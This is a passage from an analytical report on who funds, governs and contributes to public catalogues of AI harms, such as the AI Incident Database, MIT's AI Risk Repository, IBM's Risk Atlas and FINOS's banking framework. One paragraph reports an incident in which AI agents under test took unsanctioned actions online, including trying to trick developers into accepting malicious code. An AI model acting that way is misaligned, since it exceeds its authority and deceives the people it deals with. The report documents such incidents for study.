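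The database grew from about 3,300 reports when Paeth and colleagues wrote their paper to 6,173 in May 2026. If Atherton stopped, the flow of new reports could fall by half, and a reader who saw only the totals might conclude that AI had become safer.

### Who pays for the AI Incident Database

The Partnership on AI was the first organisation to back the database. The human rights group Access Now left the Partnership in 2020, frustrated by its lack of effect on companies. Partnership on AI's *Workstream* page dates the database's launch announcement to 18 November 2020. The Partnership's first funding came from multi-year grants from Apple, Amazon, Meta, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Google's subsidiary DeepMind. In 2025, companies still provided 53 per cent of its revenue and philanthropy the other 47 per cent, according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026).

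This catalogue of AI failures started out at Partnership on AI, a body that AI companies largely paid for but that has rules meant to limit their influence. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* says that its main corporate funding comes without spending conditions, that companies and non-profits must have equal numbers of board seats, and that directors do not decide the findings of individual projects. Two entries in the database offer a rough check on the companies' influence. Incident 6 is about Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which posted racist messages, and Incident 59 is about gender bias in Google Translate. Their low numbers suggest that the editors filed both early. The funders evidently didn't keep their own products out, though these entries can't show whether any particular story is missing.

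In 2022 the AI Incident Database moved to a new non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. *RAIC Holds First All-Hands Meeting* (Schwartz, 2022) lists eight full-time and part-time staff, four of them engineers. Some links with AI companies remained at first. An earlier version of the database's *About* page shows that the executive director, who also had a non-voting seat on the board, was a product manager at Google. One of the three voting members, Helen Toner of CSET, sat on OpenAI's board. Neither is on the Collaborative's board today. The current voting members are a business school professor who also works with consultancies, the head of a firm that tests AI, and a computer science professor. Labs are still represented in the broad sense that includes universities, but companies that build the leading models are not.

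In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, recommended a $100,000 grant to maintain the database. It made the grant under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. That would not have paid eight people for long, even if some were part-time.

The next large supporter, the Digital Safety Research Institute, gave labour. In February 2024 the AI Incident Database's *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future* (2024) announced that the institute would take over development of the database's code, while the Collaborative remained in charge of the data. The institute belongs to UL Research Institutes, a non-profit that grew out of the product-safety tester Underwriters Laboratories. All four engineers from the 2022 staff list now appear on the *About* page as affiliates of the institute, so UL has probably taken over much of the Collaborative's former payroll. Underwriters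 Laboratories also funds the Northwestern University research centre that one of the three voting board members founded, and three of the five people who wrote the 2025 paper on editing gave UL as their employer. UL does not sell AI models, and there is no sign that it has interfered. Still, the Collaborative could find it hard to refuse a request from UL, because so much of the work on the database depends on UL's support.

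It is hard to establish how much anyone gives the Collaborative. Cause IQ, which compiles data on non-profits, lists it as having no full-time employees. *Responsible Ai Collaborative*, from a similar service called Granted AI, shows assets of $1 and annual income of $1. The explanation is innocent, since another charity, the Players Philanthropy Fund, handles the Collaborative's money and reports its expenses. But the Collaborative's own finances tell outsiders almost nothing about who its main funders are.

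### What the sponsors get

By early 2026 the database needed more money. In *Funding the AIID* (2026), McGregor reported that hosting costs had jumped in December, after users downloaded the equivalent of nearly 80,000 full copies of the database in a month. More than 400,000 people had used it in 2025. He doubted that philanthropic grants suit routine maintenance, and proposed that companies that sell risk and compliance services sponsor the database, starting with a one-year trial. He listed four benefits for sponsors: "direct input into the development of the database", early and guaranteed access to the data, use of the brand, and unspecified extras.

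Trustible, the company leading the trial, sells software that helps businesses manage their use of AI. It announced that it would have no role in editorial decisions and would not influence which incidents the database records or how the editors evaluate them (Trustible, 2026). Its co-founder explained, "Their credibility exists because they've kept editorial control in-house".

Both statements can be true if "development" means software and data fields, and "editorial" means the choice and wording of incidents. McGregor may well have meant this. But the same post lists what contributions pay for, and the first item, "dataset development", includes adding new incidents and labelling them. A sponsor could reasonably read "direct input into the development of the database" as covering that work. The promise to stay out of editorial decisions is also the sponsor's own. A published rule of the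 Collaborative that bound every sponsor, including those that join later, would be stronger.

A lab might want fewer entries about its products, but a compliance company such as Trustible benefits from more incidents, promptly filed and clearly labelled. Its customers get an alert when the database adds an incident about a type of system, a model or a supplier they use. McGregor says in the announcement that incidents show why anyone should spend money on AI governance. If sponsors do distort the database, they are more likely to exaggerate the dangers than to hide them. They would also be likely to favour harms that businesses will pay to avoid, such as discrimination by a CV tool that could lead to a claim against an employer, over harms such as a teenager's unhealthy attachment to a chatbot.

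The arrangement could also do a lot of good by informing people who can act on an incident. If an employer has listed its CV tool in Trustible's software, it would be told about incidents involving that tool without having to search for them. Few catalogues have a way to do this. It is too early to know how often employers change anything as a result.

If a sponsor gained too much influence, the one real remedy for outsiders would be to start a new catalogue from a copy of this one. The whole dataset is free to download and the code is open source, but the new organisation would need its own engineers and someone to do Atherton's work.

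### Why companies do not report their own incidents

McGregor hoped for much more than one database, and chose the word "Collaborative" because he expected companies and governments to collect and share incidents too. Eight years after he started, this has mostly not happened. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) blames legal liability above all.

An incident record documents a harm, which a person suing a company for damages has to show. In American lawsuits, that person can demand the company's internal documents through a process called discovery. Suppose an engineer at the firm that sells the CV tool writes a memo explaining that the software has marked down the word "women's" since March because of its training data. The memo would help the firm fix the tool, but it would also be about the most useful evidence a lawyer for the rejected applicants could find,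 especially if it was honest and precise. The people who understand a failure best therefore have a strong reason not to write it down.

McGregor thinks the pressure is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a social media addiction trial whose result bears on about two thousand similar lawsuits. Courts are increasingly willing to treat software as a product that can be defective, like a car.

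This explanation is plausible, but it comes from one well-placed observer who reasons mainly from the law and cites no survey of companies or internal correspondence. Abercrombie and colleagues had reached a similar view in 2024, writing that companies fear damage to their strategy, reputation, operations and finances as well as legal trouble. If companies mainly fear liability, a law that kept incident reports out of court might lead them to file a great many. If they are more afraid of bad publicity, they would still keep quiet unless the reports were confidential or the law required them.

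McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn each one into an engineering requirement without increasing liability. This might get the CV tool's penalty on "women's" removed. But nothing would go into a public catalogue, so other firms whose tools have the same fault would learn nothing from the incident, and the captain would never find out why she was rejected. The proposal is realistic, but at least for now, it would not serve most of the purposes of a shared database.

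Governments could require companies to report incidents, as they do in other industries. McGregor argues that it is politically easy for governments to collect data on security flaws, because companies and the public both want to keep hackers out, but much harder to collect data that could help people sue powerful companies. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require reports of only the most serious or safety-critical incidents. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define a much wider range of terms, from hazards to catastrophes, and open a path to federal reporting, beginning with voluntary measures.

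He recommends that governments begin with security incidents, in which the AI system is the target of an attack, and broaden out once they have the staff and experience. Cases like the captain's would then be covered only later, because nobody attacked the CV tool, which worked as its makers had built it. McGregor suggested another starting point in his talk at NIST. Governments use a lot of AI, so they have a direct interest in recording how their own systems fail. A public employer that screened CVs with such a tool could report on it without any new power over companies.

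A lab can influence the AI Incident Database without a board seat or sponsorship deal, because it can keep a failure out by not disclosing it. The database then has to wait for a journalist, a court case or an outside tester to reveal the failure. A recent entry, Incident 1633, came from outside testing. During tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, AI agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models reportedly took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including attempts to trick real software developers into accepting malicious code. The institute reportedly contained the incident before it did any harm. Few outside testers have the kind of access the institute has.

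### AVID and the security approach

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) builds on practice in software security, the area where companies are most used to sharing information. According to Paeth and colleagues, it is modelled on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which gives each known flaw in ordinary software a single identifier so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same one.

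An entry of this kind doesn't require a victim, so an auditor could report the tool's penalty on the word "women's" before anyone lost an interview because of it. By McGregor's reasoning, companies might also find such entries less threatening than incidents, because they describe a defect rather than an injury. But an old entry could later help prove that a company knew about the defect.

The approach suits people who can run tests. Showing that the tool penalises a word requires putting two CVs through it and seeing both scores. An employer, a vendor or an auditor with their permission can do this, but the captain, who submitted one CV and got a rejection, could not.

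## Records of catalogues run by universities, companies and consortia

MIT, IBM, the finance-industry foundation FINOS and the consortium MLCommons all run catalogues that outsiders can contribute to in some way. These organisations already influence how people study, sell or buy AI. An outsider who disagrees with IBM's list is arguing with a company that uses the list when talking to customers, rather than with one person on GitHub, as with Awful AI.

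### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The repository's compilers copy risks out of published frameworks, keeping each one as originally presented, and do not take reports from people who have seen an AI system fail. Slattery and colleagues searched for these frameworks in April 2024 and, with experts' suggestions, found 17,288 documents. Two of them screened titles and summaries using software that learned from their choices and put the most promising documents first. They stopped when the software no longer turned up useful ones, leaving 9,343 documents unexamined. The team eventually kept 43 documents.

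Anyone can now suggest a document for the MIT AI Risk Repository through a form on its website. According to *Repository Updates* (2024), at least one reviewer checks each suggestion against the project's criteria, and the team keeps a public record of every document it accepts or refuses.

The chess captain would still struggle to get anything included. The form also invites people to suggest missing risks, but the published procedure covers only documents, so she would need to submit an existing list. The rule against single-sector lists would exclude one about hiring. The compilers also exclude documents about a single category of risk, and give the example of a paper solely about types of unfair decision-making. They added this second rule after registering their review plan, to keep only the most relevant documents. Both rules would exclude even a careful guide to how hiring software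 discriminates, while a general list with one line about bias could be included.

The rules suit a project that compares general lists, but they exclude much of what specialists in one harm know. Such knowledge can still enter indirectly, through general lists built from incident reports. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced nine new frameworks, including one based on 499 publicly reported incidents with generative AI and another based on 135 incidents with chatbots. A person who tells a journalist about a chatbot's failure may therefore eventually affect the repository, if a researcher builds a general list from such stories.

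Between May 2024 and March 2025, the team received 44 recommendations and accepted 22. It collected them through the form, by emailing people whose documents it had already included, and by asking experts at events such as round tables. The emails and events reach people who already work on AI risk, so the 22 acceptances are weak evidence that the general public contributes. Suggestions can still change the categories, because the team revises them when new documents don't fit. The repository had 23 subdomains at the end of 2024 and 24 a few months later.

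Five people extracted risks for the first version, and three sorted them into categories. Since the second version, a single author has done both jobs and taken unclear cases to the rest of the team. The work is even more concentrated than on Awful AI, but that probably matters less here because the author copies risks from other people's documents and does not have to decide whether a harm took place. The author's own judgement matters most when choosing categories.

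The repository has grown quickly, but the number of risks is a poor guide to how much it covers:

| Version | Frameworks added | Risks added (approximate) | Risks per framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, August 2024 | 43 | 770 | 18 |
| 2, December 2024 | 13 | 300 | 23 |
| 3, April 2025 | 9 | 600 | 67 |
| 4, December 2025 | 9 | 200 | 22 |

The nine frameworks added in version 3 brought in about twice as many risks as the thirteen in version 2, most likely because some of them divide risks more finely. The compilers also add a row each time another source mentions the same risk, so the current total of just over 1,700 rows includes repeats. Discrimination in hiring, for example, could fill a dozen rows.

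### Who wrote the lists that MIT collects

A catalogue compiled from published lists reflects the views of the people who wrote them. Slattery and colleagues recorded where the corresponding author worked for each of the 65 documents they had by March 2025. Universities accounted for 35, industry for 15, and governments, international bodies or non-governmental organisations for 15. Forty-six of the 65 worked in the United States, the United Kingdom, China or Germany. The others worked in about a dozen countries, including India, Brazil and Iran, but none in Africa. The most common affiliation was Google DeepMind, with five documents.

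Industry therefore wrote less than a quarter of the documents, but it wrote a larger share of the most cited ones. Slattery and colleagues list the 20 most cited documents with the employer of each first author, and seven of those authors worked at companies. Adding up the citations gives these seven documents 44 per cent of the total for the 20, including 37 per cent for the five from Google or DeepMind.

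To build the repository's categories, the compilers looked for an existing scheme that fitted most of the risks, then changed it to fit the rest. They chose the scheme in a 2022 paper on language models whose first author, Weidinger, worked at DeepMind, partly because the paper and its companions were among the most cited. Six of MIT's seven domains closely follow the paper's six areas of risk, with changes such as "Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion" becoming "Discrimination & toxicity". The seventh, on AI system safety, failures and limitations, mostly covers risks that did not fit the DeepMind scheme.

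The structure of the best-known university catalogue came largely from a company's researchers. This supports the claim that labs influence which hazards people think about. It gives less support to the suspicion that they leave out inconvenient ones, because the DeepMind scheme already covered discrimination, misinformation and environmental harm. MIT mainly had to add areas such as AI systems pursuing their own goals, which Weidinger's paper may have lacked because it was about language models. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that starting from someone else's scheme imposes a "lens", and say they tried to limit its effect by keeping to each source's exact wording.

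MIT's team wants the repository to be a common frame of reference and has begun to use it that way. MIT FutureTech's *MIT AI Risk Navigator* introduces a tool that connects to the repository through a shared set of categories. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports a project with Georgetown's CSET to sort more than 1,000 AI governance documents by the risks they cover, among other things. A legislator could use such a map to look for dangers that no law addresses. But the map can only show gaps in its existing categories, so a harm without its own category would be hard to notice.

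Most of this evidence of influence comes from MIT's own researchers and their partners. IBM has independently adopted the repository, though as one of several lists.

### IBM's Risk Atlas

IBM turned its AI Ethics Board's white paper on the risks of generative AI into a public catalogue, the AI Risk Atlas. It sorts risks by whether they originate in what goes into a model, the model's operation, what comes out, or non-technical matters (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025, *AI Risk Atlas*). Each entry describes a risk, explains why it is a concern, gives a public example if there is one, and points to related entries in other lists.

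IBM uses the Atlas to start conversations with businesses that are considering AI. A customer goes through the risks, decides which ones apply, and plans a response to each, using software, human oversight or both. IBM also sells software for governing AI, so, like Trustible, it benefits from a thorough list of problems but may give the most space to those that customers will pay to solve. The entry on hallucination, in which a model generates false statements, says that false output can harm "both owners and users" of AI models. It does not mention people who are neither, such as someone a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime.

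Outsiders can contribute through a related project on GitHub, which IBM launched as Risk Atlas Nexus and now calls AI Atlas Nexus. According to IBM's *Concepts*, it holds many lists, including MIT's repository, the AILuminate benchmark and a US government framework, and links corresponding entries. IBM's *Contributing a taxonomy or CoT templates* explains that to add another list, a contributor copies the project and writes a short file with the risk's name, a description and the list it belongs to.

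This is more open than MIT's procedure in one way. A trade union could contribute the kind of list about hiring software that MIT would refuse. Its list would sit beside IBM's with its own categories, so the union wouldn't have to persuade anyone to reword an existing entry.

Adding a list to Nexus does not change the Atlas. IBM's guide covers the file format but not who approves contributions. *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the system, has five authors, all at IBM Research, so IBM employees most likely decide which to accept.

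The links between lists involve judgement too. The Atlas relates hallucination to the near-synonym "confabulation" in the US government's framework, and to "overreliance" in a list by the security group OWASP. The second link takes users to a different problem, because overreliance is something people do, and they can rely too much on a system that rarely makes things up.

Few users will read all these lists. Instead, a user describes what they want to do with AI, and a language model picks out the risks to consider. A business that describes a tool for ranking job applicants might see the union's hazards near the top or not at all. Bagehorn and colleagues say people must still check the results. But someone checking a short list can easily miss what the model left out, so an outsider's entry can be in the catalogue and still have no effect.

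### A risk list written by banks

FINOS, part of the Linux Foundation, brings banks and technology firms together to work on shared software. Its AI Governance Framework lists risks and measures against them. Banks buy most of their general-purpose AI from other companies, so they have reason to list problems that a seller might prefer to leave out.

FINOS (2026), the third version of the framework, warns that a supplier may change a model without telling its customers, so that a system a bank has tested starts to behave differently. Other entries cover suppliers' outages and leaks of confidential data that a bank sends to a model on someone else's servers. OpenAI's list of catastrophic dangers covers none of these risks. A different group wrote the FINOS list, though its members are also large companies.

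Sellers also took part. FINOS (2024) credits Microsoft, GitHub and Databricks, alongside Morgan Stanley, with important roles in the wider AI project. On the day it released the first draft, FINOS also announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had become a top-tier member. The sellers' involvement evidently did not keep suppliers' faults off the list.

The October 2024 draft followed months of members-only work. FINOS counted 15 risks and 15 controls in it, while CDO Magazine's *FINOS Publishes Draft AI Adoption Framework for Financial Institutions* (2024) gave 14 risks and 16 controls. Members had already settled the scope and the first entries when FINOS then opened the work to everyone.

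Eberhardt (2025), in *AI Governance Framework v1 Released*, announced 34 "risks and mitigations" in June 2025, and FINOS (2025) gave 46 for version 2 that November. Both totals count mitigations as well as risks. Version 2 added six risks, all about AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as making payments. Version 3, from October 2026, has 24 risks, and its only addition seems to be one about malicious plug-ins. Version 2 therefore probably had 23 risks, and version 1 probably had 17.

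The project now depends on far more people than Awful AI or the AI Incident Database does. The Linux Foundation's *AI Governance Framework*, a page of statistics about the project, lists contributors from 45 companies and 13 active maintainers who can accept changes, so the project could continue if the most active one left. The median response time is three days, whereas some proposals to Awful AI have been open for years.

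The 45 members are all companies. In May 2025, *New Project Announcement* (Eberhardt, 2025) listed the employers of the project's five maintainers: Morgan Stanley, Citi, NatWest and two technology firms, Scott Logic and ControlPlane. No firm had a majority, which protects against capture by one bank or supplier, but no maintainer represented the banks' customers. Anyone can propose a change on GitHub, but contributors must sign with a real name and email address, which might deter an employee who has seen something go wrong at work.

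### Where the banks' customers appear

The FINOS working group limited its 2024 draft to generative AI tools that banks use internally. In 2025, FINOS's *AI Governance Framework*, the project's introduction for contributors, said that safety applied to "both the customer and the bank". It also said that the group would not tackle responsible or ethical AI "head on", preferring to deal with ethical questions as they came up in particular uses.

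Mentions of customers are easier to find in the current version of the FINOS catalogue. *Bias and Discrimination* describes software that repeatedly recommends rejecting loan applications from single parents or freelancers, and chatbots that give worse answers to people who write non-standard English. Another entry gives the hypothetical example of a system that refuses someone a loan after inventing a past bankruptcy. The AI companies' safety frameworks leave out everyday harms of this kind.

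The entries also list consequences, which show whose point of view the authors took. The table shows where harm to customers appears in seven of these lists.

| Risk | Consequences that come first | Place of harm to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that stray from their business purpose | Breaches of regulation | 2nd of 4 |
| Bias and discrimination | Fines and lawsuits; damage to reputation | 3rd of 4 |
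| Agents that exceed their authority | Financial loss; breaches of regulation | 3rd of 5 |
| Malicious instructions in an agent's memory | Fraud; breaches of regulation; financial loss | 4th of 6 |
| Compromised outside servers | Flawed decisions; breaches of regulation; financial loss | 4th of 6 |
| Manipulation of an agent's tools | Fraud; data breach; breaches of regulation; market manipulation; disruption | 6th of 6 |
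| Data leaks through a supplier's model | Five consequences for the bank | No separate item |

The last of these entries describes customers as people the bank must notify, whose trust it may lose and who may sue. It has no separate item for the harm a leak could do to them, such as exposing them to fraud.

The order may not be a ranking, and listing the fines first could help customers if a bank would act sooner on a warning about fines than on one about fairness. But nobody in the project has a strong reason to raise harms that are bad for customers and cost the bank little. The entry on bias also leaves out the captain's case, because it covers credit, insurance, marketing and customer service but not hiring, although banks are large employers and could well use software to score CVs.

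This matters more if regulators adopt the list. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, consulted on 12 non-binding practices for the use of AI in finance. Freas, Werry and Simon (2026), in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden, expect the practices to influence how regulators supervise banks. In its *Response to Consultation*, FINOS urged the Board to encourage the use of risk lists "maintained by neutral open-source consortia", and gave its own list as an example.

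Among other useful advice, FINOS told the Board not to rely on logs of a model's stated reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and to record decisions and actions instead. But when the Board asked whether it had missed any risks, FINOS pointed to its six entries on agents and did not mention its entry on bias. FINOS is neutral between suppliers but not between banks and their customers. If the Board took its advice, banks would help to write the list that their supervisors use.

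### Who gets a vote

The right to contribute to FINOS's list is separate from the right to run FINOS. Under FINOS's default rules, each project's maintainers make the final technical decisions, by consensus if possible and otherwise by vote. Only members can propose a new project. In 2022 FINOS advertised that each platinum member was guaranteed a board seat, gold members could vote for up to five seats, silver members could vote for one, and non-members had no seat or vote. The board's chair and vice-chair in 2025 came from RBC Capital Markets and BlackRock, according to *FINOS appoints new leadership amid expansion of global industry members* (2025).

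Outsiders have one way into the governing bodies. *Candidacies open for TOC Elections* (Knight, 2025) invited candidates for two seats on the technical committee, which reviews proposals for new projects. Any active contributor could stand, including people whose employers are not members. A customer who had contributed for long enough could therefore run, though a software engineer is much more likely to do so.

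MLCommons's open working group gives newcomers a more direct say over contents. Its consensus rule can favour small participants, because a single charity can hold up a definition even when it would lose a vote. The same rule lets a company hold up a category that would make its chatbot look bad, so it matters why each category was left out. MLCommons left out bias for a technical reason, which was that a test of a single question and answer seldom reveals it.

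That format excludes many hazards besides bias, including job losses, pollution from data centres and the concentration of power in a few companies, because a reply cannot contain them as it can hate speech or instructions for a crime. MIT puts such hazards in its socioeconomic and environmental domain, which holds 19 per cent of its entries. Including more affected people in MLCommons's working group could improve the definitions of hate or defamation, but the group could not add unemployment without designing a different kind of test.

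### How well the safeguards work

MIT and FINOS both use a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy, change and republish their lists as long as they give credit. Awful AI's readers have no assurance that they can do the same. An open licence does much more to protect a catalogue's text than to protect outsiders' influence. MIT's list would be fairly easy to take over, since it is a spreadsheet that one person updates. Critics could copy it, drop the ban on lists about a single sector, and add the guide to hiring software, but they would then have to persuade IBM and CSET to use their version. A rival to FINOS's list would face a similar problem, because much of that list's authority comes from the banks that wrote it.

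Publishing refusals is less common and takes less work, and MIT has the clearest system for it. Anyone who suspects its team of turning away a certain kind of document can check the record for a pattern. FINOS offers a partial record by keeping meeting notes and discussions on GitHub. The AI Incident Database could add a similar record without giving up any control over what it accepts. Such a record would show only how editors applied their rules, not how many people, like the captain, had nothing the rules allowed them to submit.

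Disclosure is fairly good in all these projects, at least about employers. FINOS named the firms its maintainers worked for, Slattery and colleagues give their own affiliations and those of the authors they drew on, and IBM's interest in its own Atlas is plain. This helps readers judge a list, but it doesn't widen the range of people who contribute to it.

Limits on seats or votes could reduce company influence, depending on which groups they separate. The Partnership on AI requires equal numbers of company and non-profit directors. FINOS has maintainers at several rival firms, which helps prevent one company from dominating but doesn't protect against an interest they all share. Its rules may already allow it to address this. Linux Foundation's *FINOS expands financial services open source ecosystem with six new members* describes an associate membership for non-profits, foundations and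 universities whose missions complement that of FINOS. If FINOS accepted a consumer group on those terms, the group could propose entries on behalf of bank customers, provided it could send someone to a meeting every two weeks.

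## Comparisons of what the catalogues contain and leave out

If outsiders make a difference to a catalogue, it should contain hazards that the labs' own lists lack. Several research teams have compared the hazards listed by developers, researchers, journalists and ordinary users of AI. All four groups leave out many hazards, and they tend to leave out different ones.

### What developers, researchers and journalists miss

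Developers often release an AI model with a model card, a short document that describes the model and, ideally, its risks. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined the 461,181 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in July 2024. Only 64,116 of them, or 14 per cent, had a section on risks, and in 52,983 of those the developer had left the site's template unchanged. Many of the others repeated one another, probably because developers had adapted somebody else's model and kept its warnings.

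A language model extracted the risks from what remained, and the team merged duplicates, partly by hand, to get 2,863 distinct risks. For the comparison, they sorted all 37,401 mentions, including duplicates, into the seven domains of MIT's repository. They did the same with 967 risks from the repository and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The table gives each domain's share.

| Domain | Developers (model cards) | Researchers (MIT repository) | News (AI Incident Database) |
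|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | About 40%, with the next row | 27% |
| AI failures and limitations | 37% | Included above | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Developers mostly write about faults they can see while testing, such as a model that fails on texts longer than 128 tokens (word fragments). They seldom mention how other people might misuse the model. One model card for a video generator includes the warning that it "outputs realistic faces" but doesn't explain why that matters. The AI Incident Database, by contrast, includes cases of misuse, such as fraudsters using deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. Fraud, scams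 and targeted manipulation make up 15 per cent of its incidents.

Researchers pay more attention to misuse than others do, and less to misinformation. They also write far more than anyone else about inequality, concentrated power and environmental damage. Rao and colleagues think this attention is justified because such harms build up slowly and rarely make the news.

The chess captain's case would not be new to any of the three groups. Developers commonly mention bias in hiring models, and discrimination is a large category for all three groups. Her entry could still add a product, a date and a person, which most model cards lack.

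These percentages measure each domain's share of a list, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the domain is. A warning that a thousand developers copied counts a thousand times. Rao and colleagues reasonably kept the copies because the other two sources also contain repeats, but this gives one popular model's card a lot of weight. A language model also did much of the sorting, and it matched MIT's own labels 83 per cent of the time. Errors on that scale could explain the gap between 10 and 13 per cent on misinformation, but are much less likely to explain the gap between 4 and 22 per cent on malicious use.

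Rao and colleagues call the experts' neglect of misuse and misinformation a blind spot. This assumes that the AI Incident Database reflects what happens in the world, but its contents also depend on what journalists find newsworthy, and they are more likely to cover a deepfake of a politician than a slightly unfair credit score.

The open database contains much that developers' documents leave out, though its openness may have little to do with this. One editor supplied about half of its reports, and most of the difference probably comes from his use of news articles instead of technical documents. A lab that read the news as carefully could have built much the same list.

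### How much one framework covers

Lists by experts also differ a lot from one another. The repository held 43 published frameworks when MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, announced it in 2024. The compilers had sorted the risks in these frameworks into 23 subdomains. The average framework covered about 8 subdomains (34 per cent). Nearly a quarter of the frameworks covered fewer than 5, and the most thorough covered 16.

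Unfair discrimination appeared in 63 per cent of the documents (27 of 43), competition that leads developers to cut corners in 12 per cent, and the welfare and rights of AI systems in 2 per cent (one document). These figures describe only the first version of the repository, which MIT has since enlarged.

A team that used a typical framework as its checklist would therefore never consider about two-thirds of the topics. This is a good reason to pool lists, but it is weaker evidence of oversights, because some frameworks were meant to cover only one type of model, and others may omit AI welfare because their writers decided it isn't a hazard.

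### Six filters between a harm and an entry

Catalogues of incidents do not depend on an expert's imagination, but a harm has to get through several stages before anybody can enter it. Mengesha and colleagues describe six, and the captain's case could fail at any of them:

1. Detection. Somebody has to be in a position to notice the harm. The captain sees a rejection, but not the interview she would otherwise have had.
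2. Attribution. Somebody has to recognise that AI was responsible. She may blame a recruiter, or her own CV.
3. Recording. Somebody has to make a record, and the record has to survive. The employer may delete the scores when it fills the job.
4. Disclosure. The record has to reach a person who will report it, such as a journalist or a lawyer.
5. Capture. The catalogue has to pick up the report. Most contributors to the AI Incident Database send in stories they happen to read, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to search more widely.
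6. Scope. The report has to fit the catalogue's definition of an incident.

The catalogues differ in what they include. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) quotes AIAAIC's definition of an incident, which begins with "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public". A tool that has quietly marked down women for three years does not fit "sudden" well, although AIAAIC could still list it as a controversy.

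Modest losses at each stage add up quickly. Suppose each filter lets through 90 per cent of the harms that reach it (all the rates here are invented):

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

If a harm must pass six filters to enter a catalogue, and each filter lets through 90 per cent of the harms that reach it, the catalogue records about 53 per cent of harms. If each filter lets through half, it records 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 per cent. If two groups suffer harm equally often, but one faces the 90 per cent filters and the other the 50 per cent filters, the first group will have about 34 times as many entries in the catalogue, even though its harms are less than twice as likely to pass any single filter.

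By the same calculation, a submission form can do little by itself, because it mainly helps with disclosure and capture. If it raised both from 50 to 90 per cent for the second group, the share of that group's harms in the catalogue would rise from 1.6 to about 5 per cent. The other 95 per cent would still be missing, mostly because nobody noticed them, attributed them to AI or kept a record.

Mengesha and colleagues put no numbers on the filters. They reason from known biases in reporting to say which harms are likely to get through:

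| Chance of an entry | People harmed | Kind of harm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Outspoken individuals with money and help, in English-speaking countries | Sudden, dramatic, new and plainly due to AI, often in a regulated industry | A fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates |
| Moderate | People whose cases reach a court or an academic survey | Harm that is visible but hard to pin on AI, or that someone has reason to keep quiet | A lawsuit over a biased algorithm |
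| Low | Marginalised people, and people in remote places or outside the English-speaking world | Slow, subtle and spread over many people, in an unregulated field | A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English |

The captain moves from the bottom row to the middle row if she can find a lawyer. People in the postcode example probably cannot find one, because each has lost too little to cover the cost of a lawsuit.

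### Whose harms get in

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted AIAAIC's incidents by country. The United States accounted for 424, or 46.9 per cent, and another 26 were labelled "USA; Global". The paper also counted incidents in the AI Incident Database by who had deployed the system. The seven most frequent entries were Tesla, Facebook, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, the robotaxi firm Cruise and "unknown". The six named companies, all American, accounted for about a quarter of the incidents.

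Americans build and use a lot of AI, so some of this imbalance must be real, but we can't estimate how much without figures on use in each country. The OECD's monitor also labels its entries by place, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), so a similar count should be possible there, though duplicate entries would distort it.

Language probably matters as much as country. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that submissions to the AI Incident Database come almost exclusively from English-language media. An incident in Jakarta or Lima therefore needs coverage in English before a contributor is likely to submit it. The number of articles attached to an incident also doesn't show how much attention it received, because a single prolific submitter often supplies most of them. One such submitter reported stopping the search when new articles had nothing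 to add or when time ran out.

The imbalance makes the largest AI companies appear very often, which critics of labs might welcome. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with what companies had disclosed to American investors. The study's main sample left out private firms, but OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in it except Alphabet, Google's parent. Labs evidently have not kept their failures out of these databases. The firm that sells the CV tool may escape notice because few reporters have heard of it.

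*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) drew 1,331 incidents involving children from the OECD's monitor, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. Journalists, litigants, regulators and platforms had reported all of them, and no entry contained a child's own account. The study warns that the databases under-count harms that build up gradually, such as dependence on chatbots, because they seldom produce a single event to report.

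Adults have described many harms to children, and may have described them accurately, but the children had no say. This is a gap in the data for anyone who wants open catalogues because they bring in information, and a more serious problem for those who think people are entitled to name what harms them.

### Collecting harms from users' own posts

People who would never contact a database complain about AI on social media. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at Google, starts with 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. One of Google's language models picked out 575,000 that described harm from AI, or fear of it, and grouped them into 12 categories and 47 subcategories without using an existing list as a guide.

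Two researchers compared the Reddit categories with MIT's 24 subdomains. The categories fully covered 13, partly covered 8 and missed 3, including AI welfare and the concentration of power. Reddit users also described several harms for which MIT has no category. Delivery drivers and other gig workers complained about the algorithms that set their pay. Office staff described the extra work they had to do when managers adopted AI too early. Others objected to companies training models on their data without consent.

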